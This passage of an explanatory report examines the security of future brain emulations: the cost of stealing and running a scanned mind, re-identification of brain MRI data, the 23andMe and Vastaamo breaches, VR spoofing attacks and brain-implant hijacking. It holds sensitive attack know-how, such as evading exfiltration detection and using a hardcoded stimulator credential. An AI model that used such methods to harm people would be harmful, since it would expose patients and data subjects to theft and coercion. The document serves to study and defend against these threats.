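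If the model included the slow changes but got them slightly wrong, the author expects the copy to drift, much as people change on long-term medication. It would be recognizable, but with altered learning, moods and personality. A thief could still use a confused copy to get a password, since passwords are easy to check, but an impostor would need a more accurate copy to fool the victim's family.

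Keeping the owner's simulation program secret might not stop a thief for long. Neuroscientists already share simulators such as NEURON and NEST, and a competent thief could probably adapt one if the model used ordinary neuron equations.

Simulating the body and surroundings takes far less computing power than simulating the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a complete body with muscles and soft tissue would take about a hundred trillion calculations a second, and convincing surroundings for all the senses several hundred trillion. The total is well under a thousandth of what even their spiking-neuron model of the brain needs. An emulation can get by with much less. They think video-game graphics would be adequate for testing one, although a person kept in such an environment would probably find it confining. A thief has little reason to care about that, beyond keeping the copy sane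 enough to be useful.

### Who could afford to run it

Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that running an emulation would take 10¹⁵ calculations a second if a model can treat whole groups of neurons as single units, 10¹⁸ if it has to simulate spiking neurons, 10²² if it has to simulate their electrophysiology, and 10⁴³ if it has to follow individual molecules. Many companies could run a stolen mind today if the lowest estimate is right, but nobody, including the owner, could ever run it if the highest is.

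El Capitan, an American supercomputer, has managed about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ calculations a second in a standard speed test, and Zanichelli and colleagues give $600 million as a typical price for a machine of that class. In theory, it could run the spiking model at normal human speed, but it would run the electrophysiological model nearly 6,000 times slower, so an hour of thought would take about eight months.

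Better methods may reduce the hardware needed. The LessWrong post assumes a model with five compartments per neuron, which would need 1.4 × 10¹⁹ calculations a second if the computer updated everything at every step. Updating each synapse only when a signal arrives, and storing numbers less precisely, cuts this to between 3 × 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸. Memory then becomes the limit, because the state of every synapse has to stay in fast memory even when the synapse is inactive. The post's central estimate is 20,000 H100s, Nvidia chips with 80 gigabytes of fast memory each.

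That figure is optimistic by the post's own numbers. At 80 gigabytes per chip, a three-petabyte state would need 37,500 chips and a five-petabyte state would need 62,500. To fit on 20,000 chips, the state would have to shrink to about 1.6 petabytes, which would also cut the time needed to steal it to about 15 days on the 10-gigabit line.

At $2 an hour for each chip, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour, or nearly $7 million a week. Many governments could pay that to question a copy of a rival's defence minister, but few criminals could. The post's estimates are that a senior professional's time is worth $200 an hour and that an emulation would run at one to five times human speed. A thief who had broken into enough chips could therefore make up to $1,000 an hour from the copy's work, but could try to rent the chips out for up to $40,000 an hour. Computing would have to become a few hundred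 times cheaper before Hanson's economy of cheap emulated workers was possible, or minds were worth stealing for their labour.

A thief could run the copy slowly to reduce the processing power needed. The Fudan University team's simulation of 86 billion neurons, on about 14,000 chips, ran between 65 and 119 times slower than a real brain. At that rate, an hour of questioning, as the copy experiences it, would take three to five days. The copy would not notice, because its sense of time would slow down too. Running slowly would not reduce the memory needed unless the thief kept most of the state on ordinary disks and fetched it piece by piece, which would be even slower.

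Spreading one early copy across thousands of hacked computers would not work well either. The post assumes that all the chips must agree on the state of the brain every tenth of a millisecond. A round trip between distant cities can easily take 50 milliseconds, so a copy scattered over the internet would run about 500 times slower than a person. Signals between distant parts of a real brain take several milliseconds to arrive, so clever software could exchange messages less often. Even so, the first people to run a stolen human mind will probably need a large data centre that they own or where they have an accomplice.

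### Stealing now to run later

A file that nobody can yet afford to run may still be worth stealing, because storage gets cheap long before computing does. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that $1 million would buy enough memory for an electrophysiological model by 2019, but enough computing power only between 2033 and 2068, depending on which hardware price trend continued.

The storage forecast looks about right. Scaling down a figure in the LessWrong post suggests that disks for 10 petabytes would cost between $100,000 and $500,000. The faster computing trend looks much too optimistic. It implied that $1 million would buy 10¹⁸ calculations a second by 2019, equivalent to buying about 15,000 H100s for $67 each. So it could be possible to store a mind decades before it is possible to run it.

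How long a thief would have to wait depends on prices. Sandberg and Bostrom found that the processing power a dollar buys had grown tenfold every 3.7 to 6.4 years. If that continued, the $40,000 hour would fall to $40 in 11 to 19 years. But the wait could easily be longer, because memory limits the cheaper kind of emulation and has improved more slowly. Zanichelli and colleagues compare the Earth Simulator, a Japanese supercomputer, as it was in 2004 with El Capitan twenty years later. Processing power grew about 42,000-fold, but memory only 540-fold.

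The thief can also wait for other people to solve the science. The post's author thinks that working out the rules by which neurons change is closer to a one-time job for the whole field than one repeated for each brain, because most differences between people are in their wiring. If so, a wiring map that was useless when stolen becomes valuable when a laboratory publishes the rules. Some missing details might be filled in the same way. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an experiment in mouse cortex which found that a synapse's size reliably predicts its strength, and even old images show size. Waiting can't recover details that the scan missed and nobody can infer, such as an important molecule that no one had labelled.

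Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) gives some idea of how abruptly a stolen file could become usable. He ran 100,000 simulations with random values for the level of detail an emulation needs, the budget, future hardware prices and the pace of research, and recorded which requirement was met last. In 56 percent of the successful runs it was hardware. The first emulation then costs between $1 million and $1 billion to run, so ordinary criminals have to wait until they can afford it. In 35 percent it was neuroscience, and in 8 percent scanning. In these runs computers have often been powerful enough for years before the first emulation, and $1 million is often enough to run hundreds of emulations at once, or billions in extreme cases.

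People whose scans have already leaked would be worst off if neuroscience is the last obstacle to fall. They would have little warning, since the field might seem to have made no progress for years before the breakthrough, and afterwards many people could afford to run the file. Sandberg warns that his model mostly combines his own guesses, so the 35 percent figure is not a reliable probability. The model does show that the danger from an old leak depends on the order in which the obstacles fall, which nobody knows.

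A thief who takes an encrypted scan can keep it until the key turns up or someone finds a weakness in the cipher. A bank password from 2040 will be worthless in 2060, but a family secret may not be, and a thief may still value the chance to hurt somebody. The owner therefore needs a cipher that will hold for as long as anyone might want the person in the scan.

### Why a leak is permanent

A stolen model of a mind can't be revoked the way a leaked password can. The owner of a password can pick a new one, and the computer will stop accepting the old one. This works because the password was arbitrary and a single system decides whether to accept it. People can't change the past that shaped their minds, and a stolen model will run on any suitable machine without authorization from the owner's computer.

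The copy's knowledge stops on the day of the snapshot, so the original can still guard against an impostor by changing every password, moving money to new accounts, and agreeing on a new code word with relatives. These steps don't protect what the copy already knows, including secrets that friends, patients or clients told the original in confidence and never agreed to have stored.

The police might catch the thief and wipe the machines, but they could not rule out that the thief had sold the file first. If they found a copy running, deleting it might mean killing someone who remembers being the victim. Banks and software companies do not face that problem when they clean up after a breach.

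Something like changing a password can disable a stolen copy of a mind if the mind was never stored in a form that runs by itself. Christiano's sealed programs accept only freshly signed inputs, so a thief who took one would have a file that stopped working when the signatures stopped. This protection has to be in place before the theft. In "Lena", a short story by qntm written as an encyclopedia entry, a man's brain scan spreads far beyond his control and strangers go on running it. The story is fiction, but copies of a real scan could spread and be run in the same way.

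### What might give a copy away

An owner trying to catch a theft would look at the network first. Copying 8 petabytes over a 10-gigabit-per-second line would fill it completely for two and a half months, and any administrator who checked the traffic should notice. Using only 1 percent of the line would be less conspicuous but would take 20 years.

Theft is harder to notice at a host that already handles a lot of data. The European weather centre generates 400 terabytes of new data every day. If it also held a scan, a thief who spread 8 petabytes over a year would add about 22 terabytes a day, or some 5 percent, which is easy to mistake for ordinary growth. A company that hosts running emulations would handle even more data, especially if it saved archive copies as often as Hanson expects. Zanichelli and colleagues allow two to three times the storage for backups, and those extra copies may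 be in other buildings with other staff. A theft from the backup site would not show up in the main site's network traffic, and a theft of the physical drives would not show up in either site's traffic.

Running the copy might be more conspicuous than stealing it. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 20,000 of them need up to 14 megawatts before cooling, about as much as ten thousand homes. That would stand out in a warehouse, but not in a data centre that already draws hundreds of megawatts for AI. The data centre's operator might still be able to tell the emulation from AI training or serving, because its chips would all exchange messages thousands of times a second for days on end. But a lawful emulation would produce the same pattern, so the operator would still have to find out whose mind it was.

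Power use will also become a poorer clue that someone is running a stolen emulation. In most of Sandberg's simulated futures, the first emulations use far more energy than a human brain, and in some they use more than the world's electricity production in 2010. But they use very little in futures where the necessary neuroscience is the last obstacle and is worked out late. Power use would therefore be least useful as a clue when an old stolen scan is easiest to run.

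A copy that a thief uses for work or fraud has to communicate with somebody, so it might also expose the theft by slipping a warning into what it writes or says. But the thief can read every message before sending it, and can restart the copy from an earlier snapshot whenever it tries this. An interrogator doesn't need to let any messages out. The copy also may not know that anything is wrong, if its captors tell it that this is a routine restart.

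Before the scan, a person could memorize a false password to an account that only raises an alarm, which the copy could then give under questioning. The interrogator could restart the copy a thousand times and compare its answers, so the plan works best for somebody stubborn enough to give the false password nearly every time. Even after comparing answers, the interrogator could find out whether a password was real only by trying it. The alarm would alert the original that someone was running a copy, but it might not reveal who or where.

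## What leaked brain images and other permanent personal data reveal today

Nobody has stolen a brain scan that can run, but criminals have stolen other records that people cannot change, such as genomes and therapy notes. The usual way to make such data safe to share is to remove the owner's name. Researchers have tested how well this protects brain images, and several large breaches show what happens when names are still attached.

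### Matching a scan to a photograph

A head MRI records the skin as well as the brain, so software can reconstruct the person's face from it. Schwarz, Kremers and colleagues (2019), in *Identification of Anonymous MRI Research Participants with Face-Recognition Software*, tested whether such faces can be used to identify people. They reconstructed the faces of 84 volunteers from their scans, made ten photograph-like pictures of each, and trained Microsoft's face-recognition service on them. Then they gave the service five real photographs of each volunteer. Jwa, Koyejo and Poldrack (2024), in *Demystifying the likelihood of reidentification in neuroimaging data*, report that it ranked the right scan first for 70 of the 84 people (83 percent) and in the top five for 80 of them.

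The test was easier than many real searches would be, because the task was to find a known person's scan among 84. Someone who knows that a neighbour took part in a study could search in the same way. Searching the whole world for the owner of a nameless scan is notably harder, according to the *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop*, an account of a meeting on removing identities from medical images.

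Open databases of brain scans commonly require researchers to remove the face first, which is called defacing. In 2021 Schwarz's team tested an updated version of Microsoft's software on scans of 157 people. It matched 97 percent of the intact scans. Two common defacing programs each cut that rate to 10 percent, and a third cut it to 3 percent. Most of the remaining matches came from scans where the program had left part of the face behind. When the team filled in the missing area with an average face, the rates rose to between 28 and 38 percent, so a skilled attacker can partly undo the protection.

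Even those rates would fall in a larger group. Jwa and colleagues simulated this with artificial people, each represented by 1,000 random features, and added enough noise to reproduce the success rates that Schwarz's team had found among 157 people. When they enlarged the group, success for defaced scans fell from about 10 percent to 0.8 percent among 6,500 people, roughly the number of Black women aged 25 to 29 in the Pittsburgh area, and to 0.03 percent among the area's 865,000 adults aged 20 to 49. For scans with an average face filled in, it fell from 38 percent to 8.6 percent and then 0.6 percent. Defacing therefore protects people well against a stranger with many photographs, but less well against someone who already knows their age, sex, race and city. The simulation is not reassuring about scans with the face left in, for which the success rate starts at 97 percent.

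Better software has made old scans riskier. Jwa and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a 2009 program matched 27.5 percent of faces rebuilt from CT scans to photographs. That experiment used a different kind of scan, so it is only roughly comparable with the 97 percent match rate in 2021. Still, somebody who published an intact scan in 2009 because the risk looked modest could not have taken it back in 2021. Microsoft has since restricted access to its service, but this helps only a little. In *Measuring the Potential Risk of Re-identification of Imaging Research Participants*, Prakaashana, Savvides and colleagues (2025) matched 58 to 59 percent of 182 people using free software, compared with 98 percent using Microsoft's product.

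### Matching a scan to another scan

Defacing a scan leaves the brain, and brains differ enough in shape to identify their owners. Sharma, Pölönen and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Linkage of Brain MRI using Image Similarity Measures*, used two scans of each of 227 people from different phases of an Alzheimer's disease study. The phases used different scanners, and most people's two scans were one to three years apart. The researchers removed everything except the brain from the images, aligned them with a standard template, and scored the similarity of each pair with four methods. Two of the methods correctly distinguished every same-person pair from every different-person pair, even though 35 participants had declined from normal cognition to mild impairment, or from impairment to dementia, between scans.

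The method needs only standard, freely available tools and no training on earlier scans of the person, but it does need decent images. In a test on five volunteers scanned at eight sites, poor images from two sites cut the share of same-person pairs it found to between 86 and 90 percent with three of the scoring methods, and the fourth scoring method failed. The method might also make mistakes among millions of people, because 227 people is far fewer than a national health service treats.

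Brain activity identifies people too. Functional MRI tracks blood oxygen across the brain, and researchers can calculate how closely the signals from any two regions rise and fall together. The resulting table is far coarser than a connectome because it covers a few hundred regions instead of billions of neurons. In 2015, Finn and colleagues used such tables to recognize people from one scanning session to another. They identified up to 95 percent of 126 people at rest, according to *Spine-prints*, a study that applies the same idea to the spinal cord. Sharma and colleagues put the figure at 98 to 99 percent. Guessing would be right 0.8 percent of the time.

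It would be hard to hide someone by deleting the most identifying correlations from the table. *High-accuracy individual identification using a "thin slice" of the functional connectome* (Byrge and Kennedy, 2019) reports that, in about 3,300 scans, as few as 40 of the 64,620 correlations were enough to identify a person, and no particular correlation or brain network was necessary. *Functional connectome fingerprinting across the lifespan* reports that the same kind of matching worked at every age in 483 people aged 18 to 89, though less strongly in middle age.

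Some laboratories now share an embedding of a scan instead of the scan itself. An embedding is a list of a few hundred to about two thousand numbers that a neural network computes from the image and that other software can use. Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI*, tested five such networks, none of them trained to identify people. They assumed an attacker who has the published embeddings, the same public network, and a different scan of the person. The attacker runs that scan through the network and looks for the closest published embedding. With the most revealing network, the closest embedding belonged to the right person up to 99 percent of the time in a dataset of 69 people, and more than 90 percent of the time in one of 150. The 69 people had up to 12 scans each, so there were often several correct matches,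 and an attacker would probably do worse with fewer scans per person.

The lists also revealed facts that the data's owner had withheld. Bajar and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on lists from some participants and used it to predict the recorded sex of others. After adjusting for the balance of men and women, its accuracy was about 91 percent in one dataset and 96 percent in the other. Few people keep their sex secret, but the attack needed neither a second scan of the person nor a successful match, so removing names would not prevent it.

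Bajar's team also cites its own earlier test of four defacing methods, in which software that compared brain features could still re-identify 66 to 73 percent of subjects afterward. Removing the face from a scan therefore protects subjects against someone who has their photograph, but much less against someone who has another scan of them.

### What counts as anonymous

Matching two scans reveals a person's name only if one of the scans is already labelled with it. Pernet, Arvaneh and colleagues (2026), in *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data*, give this as the main reason they are not more worried. They rated 34 kinds of brain data and classed only one, raw MRI and CT scans with the face intact, as identifiable. They classed 20 as distinctive, meaning a skilled person could single somebody out but would have no obvious way to name them, and 13 as low risk.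 Recordings of the brain's electrical activity were among the distinctive kinds, partly because they also pick up personal patterns in eye blinks and muscle activity.

This is sensible advice for a researcher deciding whether to publish. The panel members work with brain data and want to share it, and they complain that colleagues harm data sharing by writing "identification" when they mean only that brains are unique. They therefore have some interest in a reassuring answer, though they published all their ratings. They also left out brains with visible abnormalities, and the age and sex that usually accompany a scan.

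The reassurance depends on two conditions that a thief could undermine. One is the lack of public collections that link brains to names. Hospitals have such collections, and a thief who got into one could use it to put names on scans that researchers had published without them. The other condition is legal. Sharma and colleagues explain that European data protection law considers only the means that someone is "reasonably likely" to use to identify a person, and does not count unlawful means as reasonable. On that reading, a scan can be legally anonymous even if a thief with a stolen hospital archive could identify the person scanned within minutes.

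A stored scan detailed enough to build an emulation would be even harder to anonymize. It should record the shape of the brain in far more detail than an MRI does, so anyone with an old hospital scan of the same person could probably match the two, unless preparing the tissue had badly distorted it. A thief who could run the emulation would not need a matching scan, because they could ask the emulation its name.

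### Image archives left open

Some hospitals leave patients' scans openly accessible online. The security firm CybelAngel scanned around 4.3 billion internet addresses and, without using hacking tools, found more than 45 million medical imaging files that could be opened without a username or password, on over 2,140 servers in 67 countries. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Millions of Medical Imaging Files Freely Accessible on Unprotected Servers*, some other systems had login pages that accepted a blank username and password. The exposed data included names, birth dates, addresses and diagnoses, so patients could be identified without face recognition. CybelAngel's researchers warned of blackmail and fraud, but the number of people who had already copied the files cannot be inferred from a count of open files.

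A newer count by Forescout, another security company, found more than 5,500 medical information systems exposed online in 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Medical devices patients rely on most are least prepared for quantum attacks* (2026). About 2,200 of them, or 40 percent, were image archives. The two counts measure different things, because a system that is reachable from the internet may still require a password, so comparing them doesn't show whether hospitals have become more careful.

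Forescout also examined more than 2.5 million devices on over 50 healthcare networks to see whether hospitals' encryption would withstand quantum computers, which may one day break today's ciphers. Only 6 percent of the connected medical devices used remote-access software that could support quantum-resistant encryption, compared with 50 percent of ordinary IT equipment. Even the devices that could support it may not have had it switched on. A laboratory that scanned brains would have the same problem if it used medical equipment that stays in service for years and depends on its manufacturer for updates.

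### 23andMe, a breach and then a sale

The American company 23andMe analysed DNA from saliva that customers sent by post. In 2023, attackers logged in with passwords leaked from other websites, which some customers had also used for 23andMe. According to the Oregon Attorney General's release *AG Rayfield Announces Multistate Settlement of Bankruptcy Claims Against 23andMe*, the company did not require a second login step, did not check passwords against lists of stolen ones, and failed to act on a massive spike in login attempts. The breach affected 6.9 million customers.

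Investigators in California found that intruders had been active at 23andMe for five months before anyone noticed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *23andMe to pay $6 million to settle allegations it mishandled customers' genetic data* (2026). The company lacked monitoring likely to detect a breach, and began to investigate only when the data appeared for sale on the dark web. Five months is roughly long enough to copy an 8-petabyte emulation twice over a 10-gigabit-per-second line.

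The data on sale included details of customers' ancestry, and the breach also exposed raw genetic information and health reports. FOX 5 Atlanta's *23andMe settlement* notes that nobody has established how many people bought or downloaded the stolen profiles. 23andMe first denied there had been a breach, then blamed its customers' passwords. In March 2025 it filed for bankruptcy, citing the breach, the lawsuits that followed and falling demand.

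The customers' data were now assets the company could sell. In July 2025 a nonprofit controlled by 23andMe's co-founder, Anne Wojcicki, bought the data and the rest of the business for $305 million, according to CNA's *Judge approves $46.75 million payout for 23andMe data breach victims*. California had tried to stop the sale because state law requires a customer's explicit consent before a company transfers genetic data, but two courts overruled the objection. California appealed, and in October 2026 it agreed to settle this dispute and the state's own lawsuit over the breach for $6 million, if the bankruptcy court approves.

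Bankruptcy also limited what the company paid for the breach. A group of 42 attorneys general agreed to claims of $150 million, but the estate could pay only $18 million, or 12%. A separate $46.75 million settlement covers only American customers who filed a claim. Split among all 6.9 million affected customers, it would come to less than $7 each.

In the sale, the buyer had to accept stricter security and an advisory board and follow privacy laws without exceptions. Smalley (2026) reports in *23andMe successor settles with California for $6 million over cybersecurity failings* that customers will keep the right to delete their data and have their samples destroyed. Deleting the company's copy does not remove the copies that the thieves sold.

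If a company storing brain scans went bankrupt, the scans' owners would be in a weaker position than 23andMe's customers were. Those customers were alive and could read about the sale, complain to an attorney general, or delete their records. The owner of a stored scan would probably be dead, and Pernet and colleagues note that the EU's data protection law does not cover the dead, though member states may write their own rules. The buyer could also run the scanned people as emulations, unless someone had encrypted the scans and kept the keys out of the sale.

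### Vastaamo, where a stranger had the notes

The patient database of Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy provider, is probably the closest thing to the contents of people's minds that criminals have yet stolen. An intruder copied it in November 2018. According to Demokraatti's *Aleksanteri Kivimäelle liki seitsemän vuotta vankeutta* (2026), he used someone else's username, and the system did not require a password.

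Anyone who had the file could also read the names and the notes. A district court found that Vastaamo had stored them in plain text without adequate encryption, and gave the former chief executive a three-month suspended sentence. An appeal court overturned the conviction in December 2025, ruling that neither data protection law nor Finnish health law had required him to encrypt the records, according to MTV Uutiset's *Hovioikeus antaa tänään tuomionsa Aleksanteri Kivimäen Vastaamo-syytteistä*. The law may likewise not require a company that stores brain scans to encrypt them.

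The intruder published the records of about 33,000 people in three batches and demanded money from patients. Finnish courts concluded that the intruder was Aleksanteri Kivimäki. He denied it, and his lawyer argued that no single piece of evidence proved his guilt. Maaseudun Tulevaisuus' *Hovioikeus kovensi Aleksanteri Kivimäen Vastaamo-tuomion kuuteen vuoteen ja 11 kuukauteen* lists the counts, which included 20 of aggravated extortion, 20,746 of attempted aggravated extortion and 9,231 of spreading private information. In February 2026 the appeal court raised his sentence from six years and three months to six years and 11 months, one month below the maximum. Kaleva's *Aleksanteri Kivimäki on etsintäkuulutettu* (2026) reports that in July the Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal, and that by then the authorities were looking for him.

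*Vastaamo-uhrien korvausten maksimi 2 000 euroon* (Piiroinen, 2026) reports that, under rulings by Finland's Insurance Court, victims can receive between 1,000 and 2,000 euros for their suffering, depending on how sensitive their records were. Their lawyers said in February that people who had not previously had the strength to claim were still coming forward, more than seven years after the theft. The settlement process stays open until 2029. The notes are still on other people's computers, even if prison stops Kivimäki from sending more demands.

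The harm from leaked therapy notes eventually fades as the patients and the people they talked about die, but the harm from a stolen brain scan has no such limit, because running it creates a new victim each time.

### What these thieves could not do

None of these data can be run as an emulation. Kivimäki had only what patients had told their therapists and the therapists had written down, and he could not ask follow-up questions. Patients could also read their own records to learn what he knew. Someone whose working scan had leaked could not find out this way, because the thief could ask the copy about anything it remembered. A genome or a set of notes also cannot be mistreated, so these breaches harmed only people outside the files.

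These breaches may exaggerate the danger from stolen brain scans while emulations are still expensive to run. Kivimäki could threaten more than 20,000 people because reading a therapy note and sending an email cost almost nothing. If running an early emulation cost $40,000 an hour, questioning 20,000 stolen minds for an hour each would cost $800 million, so a criminal would have to choose a few. The criminal could still email all 20,000 people and threaten to publish their scans without running any of them.

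## Laboratory attacks on what a brain or a user senses

The host of a running emulation could harm the emulated person by changing what they see, hear and feel, without first having to copy a file as the intruder at Vastaamo did. So could an outsider who took over the host's machines. Nobody can test this on an emulation yet, but researchers have disturbed simulated neurons, trapped headset users in a fake virtual world and found ways to break into brain implants.

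### What the host supplies

A computer runs an emulation in small steps. At each step, the program takes the current state of the simulated brain and the signals arriving from its senses, and works out the next state:

*s*(t+1) = *f*(*s*(t), *i*(t))

In this equation, *s* is the state of the brain, *i* is the sensory input, and *f* is the set of rules for how neurons behave. The person can learn about the outside world only through *i*, which the host's software produces. A living brain also depends on signals from its nerves, but nobody controls all of a living person's nerves at once. For an emulation, one program on one company's machines could supply all the signals from the eyes, ears, skin and stomach.

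The host could easily forge a message by changing some text. Impersonating someone takes more work because the host must imitate a face, a voice and a way of talking. The host could also isolate somebody by discarding their incoming mail and telling them that nobody had written.

The host could also replay old input. Repeating a whole day would seem strange to anyone who remembered it, unless the host had also restored them from that morning's snapshot. A single replayed message is harder to spot. For example, the host could resend a note from last year in which a friend said the host was treating everyone well. The friend really wrote it, but it might no longer be true.

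An emulation can't feel itself being slowed or paused, because outside time does not appear in the equation it runs on. A host could therefore run somebody at a tenth of normal speed and show them a calendar that matched their own experience. If the law gave them five years to sue the host, the deadline would pass after they had experienced only six months. Letters might not reveal the slowdown, but a live call would, because the caller would seem to talk ten times too fast. The host would have to forge calls or find an excuse for not allowing them.

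A host could instead run an emulated person at normal speed and slow the wall clock, so that a ten-hour shift seemed to last eight. This is more likely to fail, because some tiredness would build up in the simulated neurons. But the host would supply hunger and other bodily cues, and people judge long intervals poorly without a clock.

### Disturbing simulated neurons

An attacker could also interfere with the neurons that process the senses. A group centred on the University of Murcia in Spain has simulated this to find out what someone might do through a brain implant. López Bernal, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues (2020), in *Cyberattacks on Miniature Brain Implants to Disrupt Spontaneous Neural Signaling*, had no realistic wiring diagram to work from. Instead, they trained a small artificial neural network to find the way out of a maze of 49 squares, then copied its 276 units and their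 connections into a simulator of spiking neurons to stand in for a patch of a mouse's visual cortex. The simulated mouse spent one second on each of the 27 squares along the best route, and neurons that dealt with the squares in view received a stronger current.

The first attack, called neuronal flooding, raised the voltage of up to 105 of the 200 neurons in the first layer at the same instant. This single jolt came in the first second, but in the last second the network still produced about 700 fewer spikes than the undisturbed network. The jolted neurons fired early, so their signals reached the next layer more spread out in time and were less likely to add up to a new spike. The number of neurons attacked mattered much more than the size of the jolt.

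The second attack, neuronal scanning, jolted the 200 neurons one at a time, 134 milliseconds apart, which took almost the whole run. It had little effect over the first five squares, but the damage accumulated. Jolts of 20 millivolts or more changed the timing of about 68 percent of spikes. Neither attack required knowing what any neuron was doing.

In *Neuronal Jamming Cyberattack Over Invasive BCI* (2021), three members of the same group, López Bernal, Huertas Celdrán and Martínez Pérez, added an attack that silences chosen neurons by holding them at their lowest voltage. In the worst case, it removed about 5,000 spikes from the run. They also switched off units in the original maze-solving network. The mouse then wandered erratically, but it always found the exit once the attack stopped. When the attack lasted for the whole run, silencing up to 20 units was enough to keep the mouse from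 getting out.

In the maze experiment, the artificial network chose every move, and the spiking neurons chose none. The researchers connect the two networks by a correlation of −0.66 between the number of spikes in one and the number of steps the mouse took in the other. But spikes fell and steps rose as the researchers attacked more neurons, and their own figures (−0.99 and 0.66) show that this alone would produce a correlation of about −0.65. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that losing spikes would make a mouse get lost. López Bernal's 2020 paper also includes a warning that the network is not comparable to a real brain. *Eight Reasons Why Cybersecurity on Novel Generations of Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2021) compares a larger family of attacks, but again on a simulation derived from a maze-solving network.

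These attacks would be easier to carry out on an emulation than on a living brain. An attacker using an implant can reach only the neurons near its electrodes, but an emulation's neurons are numbers in the host computer's memory, and whoever controls the host could change any of them, as the researchers did. Random changes would probably cause confusion or a seizure, though, rather than a convincing false scene. To make somebody see a friend by setting neurons one at a time, an attacker would have to know what each neuron represents. Whoever controls the host doesn't need to know this, because they can add the friend to the simulated room and let the person's own visual system process the image.

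### Hijacking a virtual-reality headset

An experiment at the University of Chicago came closer to forging a person's surroundings. *Inception Attacks* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an app for Meta's Quest headsets that imitates the headset's home screen and some of its apps. When the user quits an app to return to the home screen, a hidden script opens the imitation instead. From then on, the attacker can record or change what the user sees, hears and types.

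The researchers tried the attack on 27 people aged 20 to 30 from their own institution, who thought the study was about their experience of VR apps. Nine of them used VR at least weekly, and eight had never used it. Each person explored an app or two for about ten minutes, returned to the home screen, and used the browser to fill in a form that asked for their institutional ID. Then they repeated the exercise with other apps, but with a fake home screen and browser. All 27 gave their ID again. Only one, a daily VR user, voiced suspicion before the researchers revealed the trick, and that person said they would probably have investigated if it had not been a study.

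Once they knew about the attack, 14 of the 27 participants remembered something odd, such as a cursor of a different size, but 13 of those 14 had put it down to ordinary glitches. Regular VR users were more likely to recall something odd (seven of nine, compared with seven of the other 18), but they were not much more suspicious. Several of the most experienced said they were used to VR misbehaving, and one said they would assume the company had updated the software.

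No comparison group did the second round on the real home screen, so some of the 14 may have remembered ordinary glitches only because the researchers had just told them about an attack. The participants also had no reason to be wary, and each session lasted only about half an hour. Someone who prepared before being scanned and then lived in the simulated world for years would have far more chances to catch a mistake.

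A second study tested whether people notice when an attacker replaces the person they are talking to with recordings. Twelve people each talked in VRChat, a social app, with an interviewer's avatar that asked four simple questions. The first two questions were live, and the attacker replaced the last two with recordings. Two people became suspicious, both from the group of four who spoke to the interviewer every day. One had asked for a question to be clarified and got no answer, and the other thought a recording sounded generic and indifferent. Familiarity probably helps people notice, but the evidence is thin. If it made no difference, both suspicious people would still come from that group by chance one time in 11.

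A host would have an easier job than these attackers did. They had no recording ready when the participant asked for clarification, and their live audio arrived about half a second late. A host could pause the emulation while it prepared a good answer. If the person became suspicious anyway, the host could restore a snapshot from before the mistake and try something else.

Headset users can also take the headset off. Yang and colleagues describe a weaker version of the attack for headsets whose owners have not turned on developer mode, which lets them install software from outside the official store. On those headsets, the fake app can't intercept the controller's home button, so pressing it always gets the user out. An emulation would need a similar button that its host could not intercept, but on ordinary computers the host would control the button too.

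### Brain implants

Some living people already have brain implants that an attacker might control. A deep brain stimulator sends electrical pulses through electrodes in the brain to treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease. Laurie Pycroft and colleagues at Oxford reviewed the security of these devices in 2016 and called unauthorized control of one "brainjacking". One of the researchers wrote in a World Economic Forum article (2016) that experts had already shown they could breach pacemakers and insulin pumps.

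A later paper, *Brainjacking in deep brain stimulation and autonomy* (2018), distinguishes blind attacks from targeted ones. In a blind attack, someone who knows nothing about the patient switches the stimulator off or turns it up far enough to damage tissue. In a targeted attack, the attacker uses details of the patient's condition and device to produce a particular effect. The paper describes any such attack on a deep brain stimulator as "currently hypothetical".

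In 2018 Eduard Marin and colleagues used inexpensive equipment to work out the complete wireless protocol of a widely used commercial neurostimulator, according to their abstract in the archive of CPS-VO, an online research community. The Register's *Surprise! Wireless brain implants are insecure* (2018) reported that the signals were unprotected, and that a successful attacker might cause sensory loss, disability or death by changing the voltage.

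The latest stimulators come with software that doctors or patients run on ordinary phones and tablets over Bluetooth, which gives attackers more targets. Medical Device Network, a trade publication, reports that a team examining these stimulators found a serious vulnerability and several misconfigurations. A simpler flaw became public in August 2026. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18164* (2026), an entry in a catalogue kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, every unit of one device has the same undocumented built-in credential, and an attacker within Bluetooth range can use it to change the brain stimulation at will. The entry does not specify whether the device is implanted or worn on the head.

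Schroder, Sirbu and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber Risks to Next-Gen Brain-Computer Interfaces*, cite a 2020 survey in which none of seven leading devices encrypted its data, though several were laboratory designs. Among the risks unique to brain interfaces, they also list adding images to what a patient sees or removing them. This is the closest the implant literature comes to describing an attack that causes false perception, but it is part of a hypothetical threat model, and nobody has demonstrated it on a patient.

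Researchers are beginning to test the software used with visual implants. *Fuzzing the brain* (2025) describes automated stress tests, run in simulation, of programs that turn pictures into stimulation for the retina or the visual cortex. The tests look for pictures that make a program stimulate unsafely. The software for an emulation's simulated senses does a similar job, and some pictures might make it malfunction too.

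In *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods*, Bagley, Rose and colleagues (2026) conclude that security research lags well behind the devices. They warn that an attacker who could make enough neurons fire in sync might cause a seizure, which can be fatal if prolonged. *Mind the gap*, a 2025 paper on implant trials, reports that most of the ethics boards that approve the trials have no cybersecurity expert.

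The evidence from implants is therefore fairly good on whether attackers could gain access to a device, but weak on whether they could then deceive anybody. With today's stimulators, an attacker might cause shaking or alter a patient's mood, but could not make the patient see a particular face.

### Could the person tell from inside?

An emulated person who suspected the host of manipulating them would have few tools for finding out. Bagley and colleagues know of no well-validated way to measure whether somebody's thinking has gone wrong, and point out that a monitor built to measure this would become another target. The person would have to rely on checks agreed on with friends. How well these checks work depends on whether the host can only choose the input *i*, can also read the state *s*, or can change *s*.

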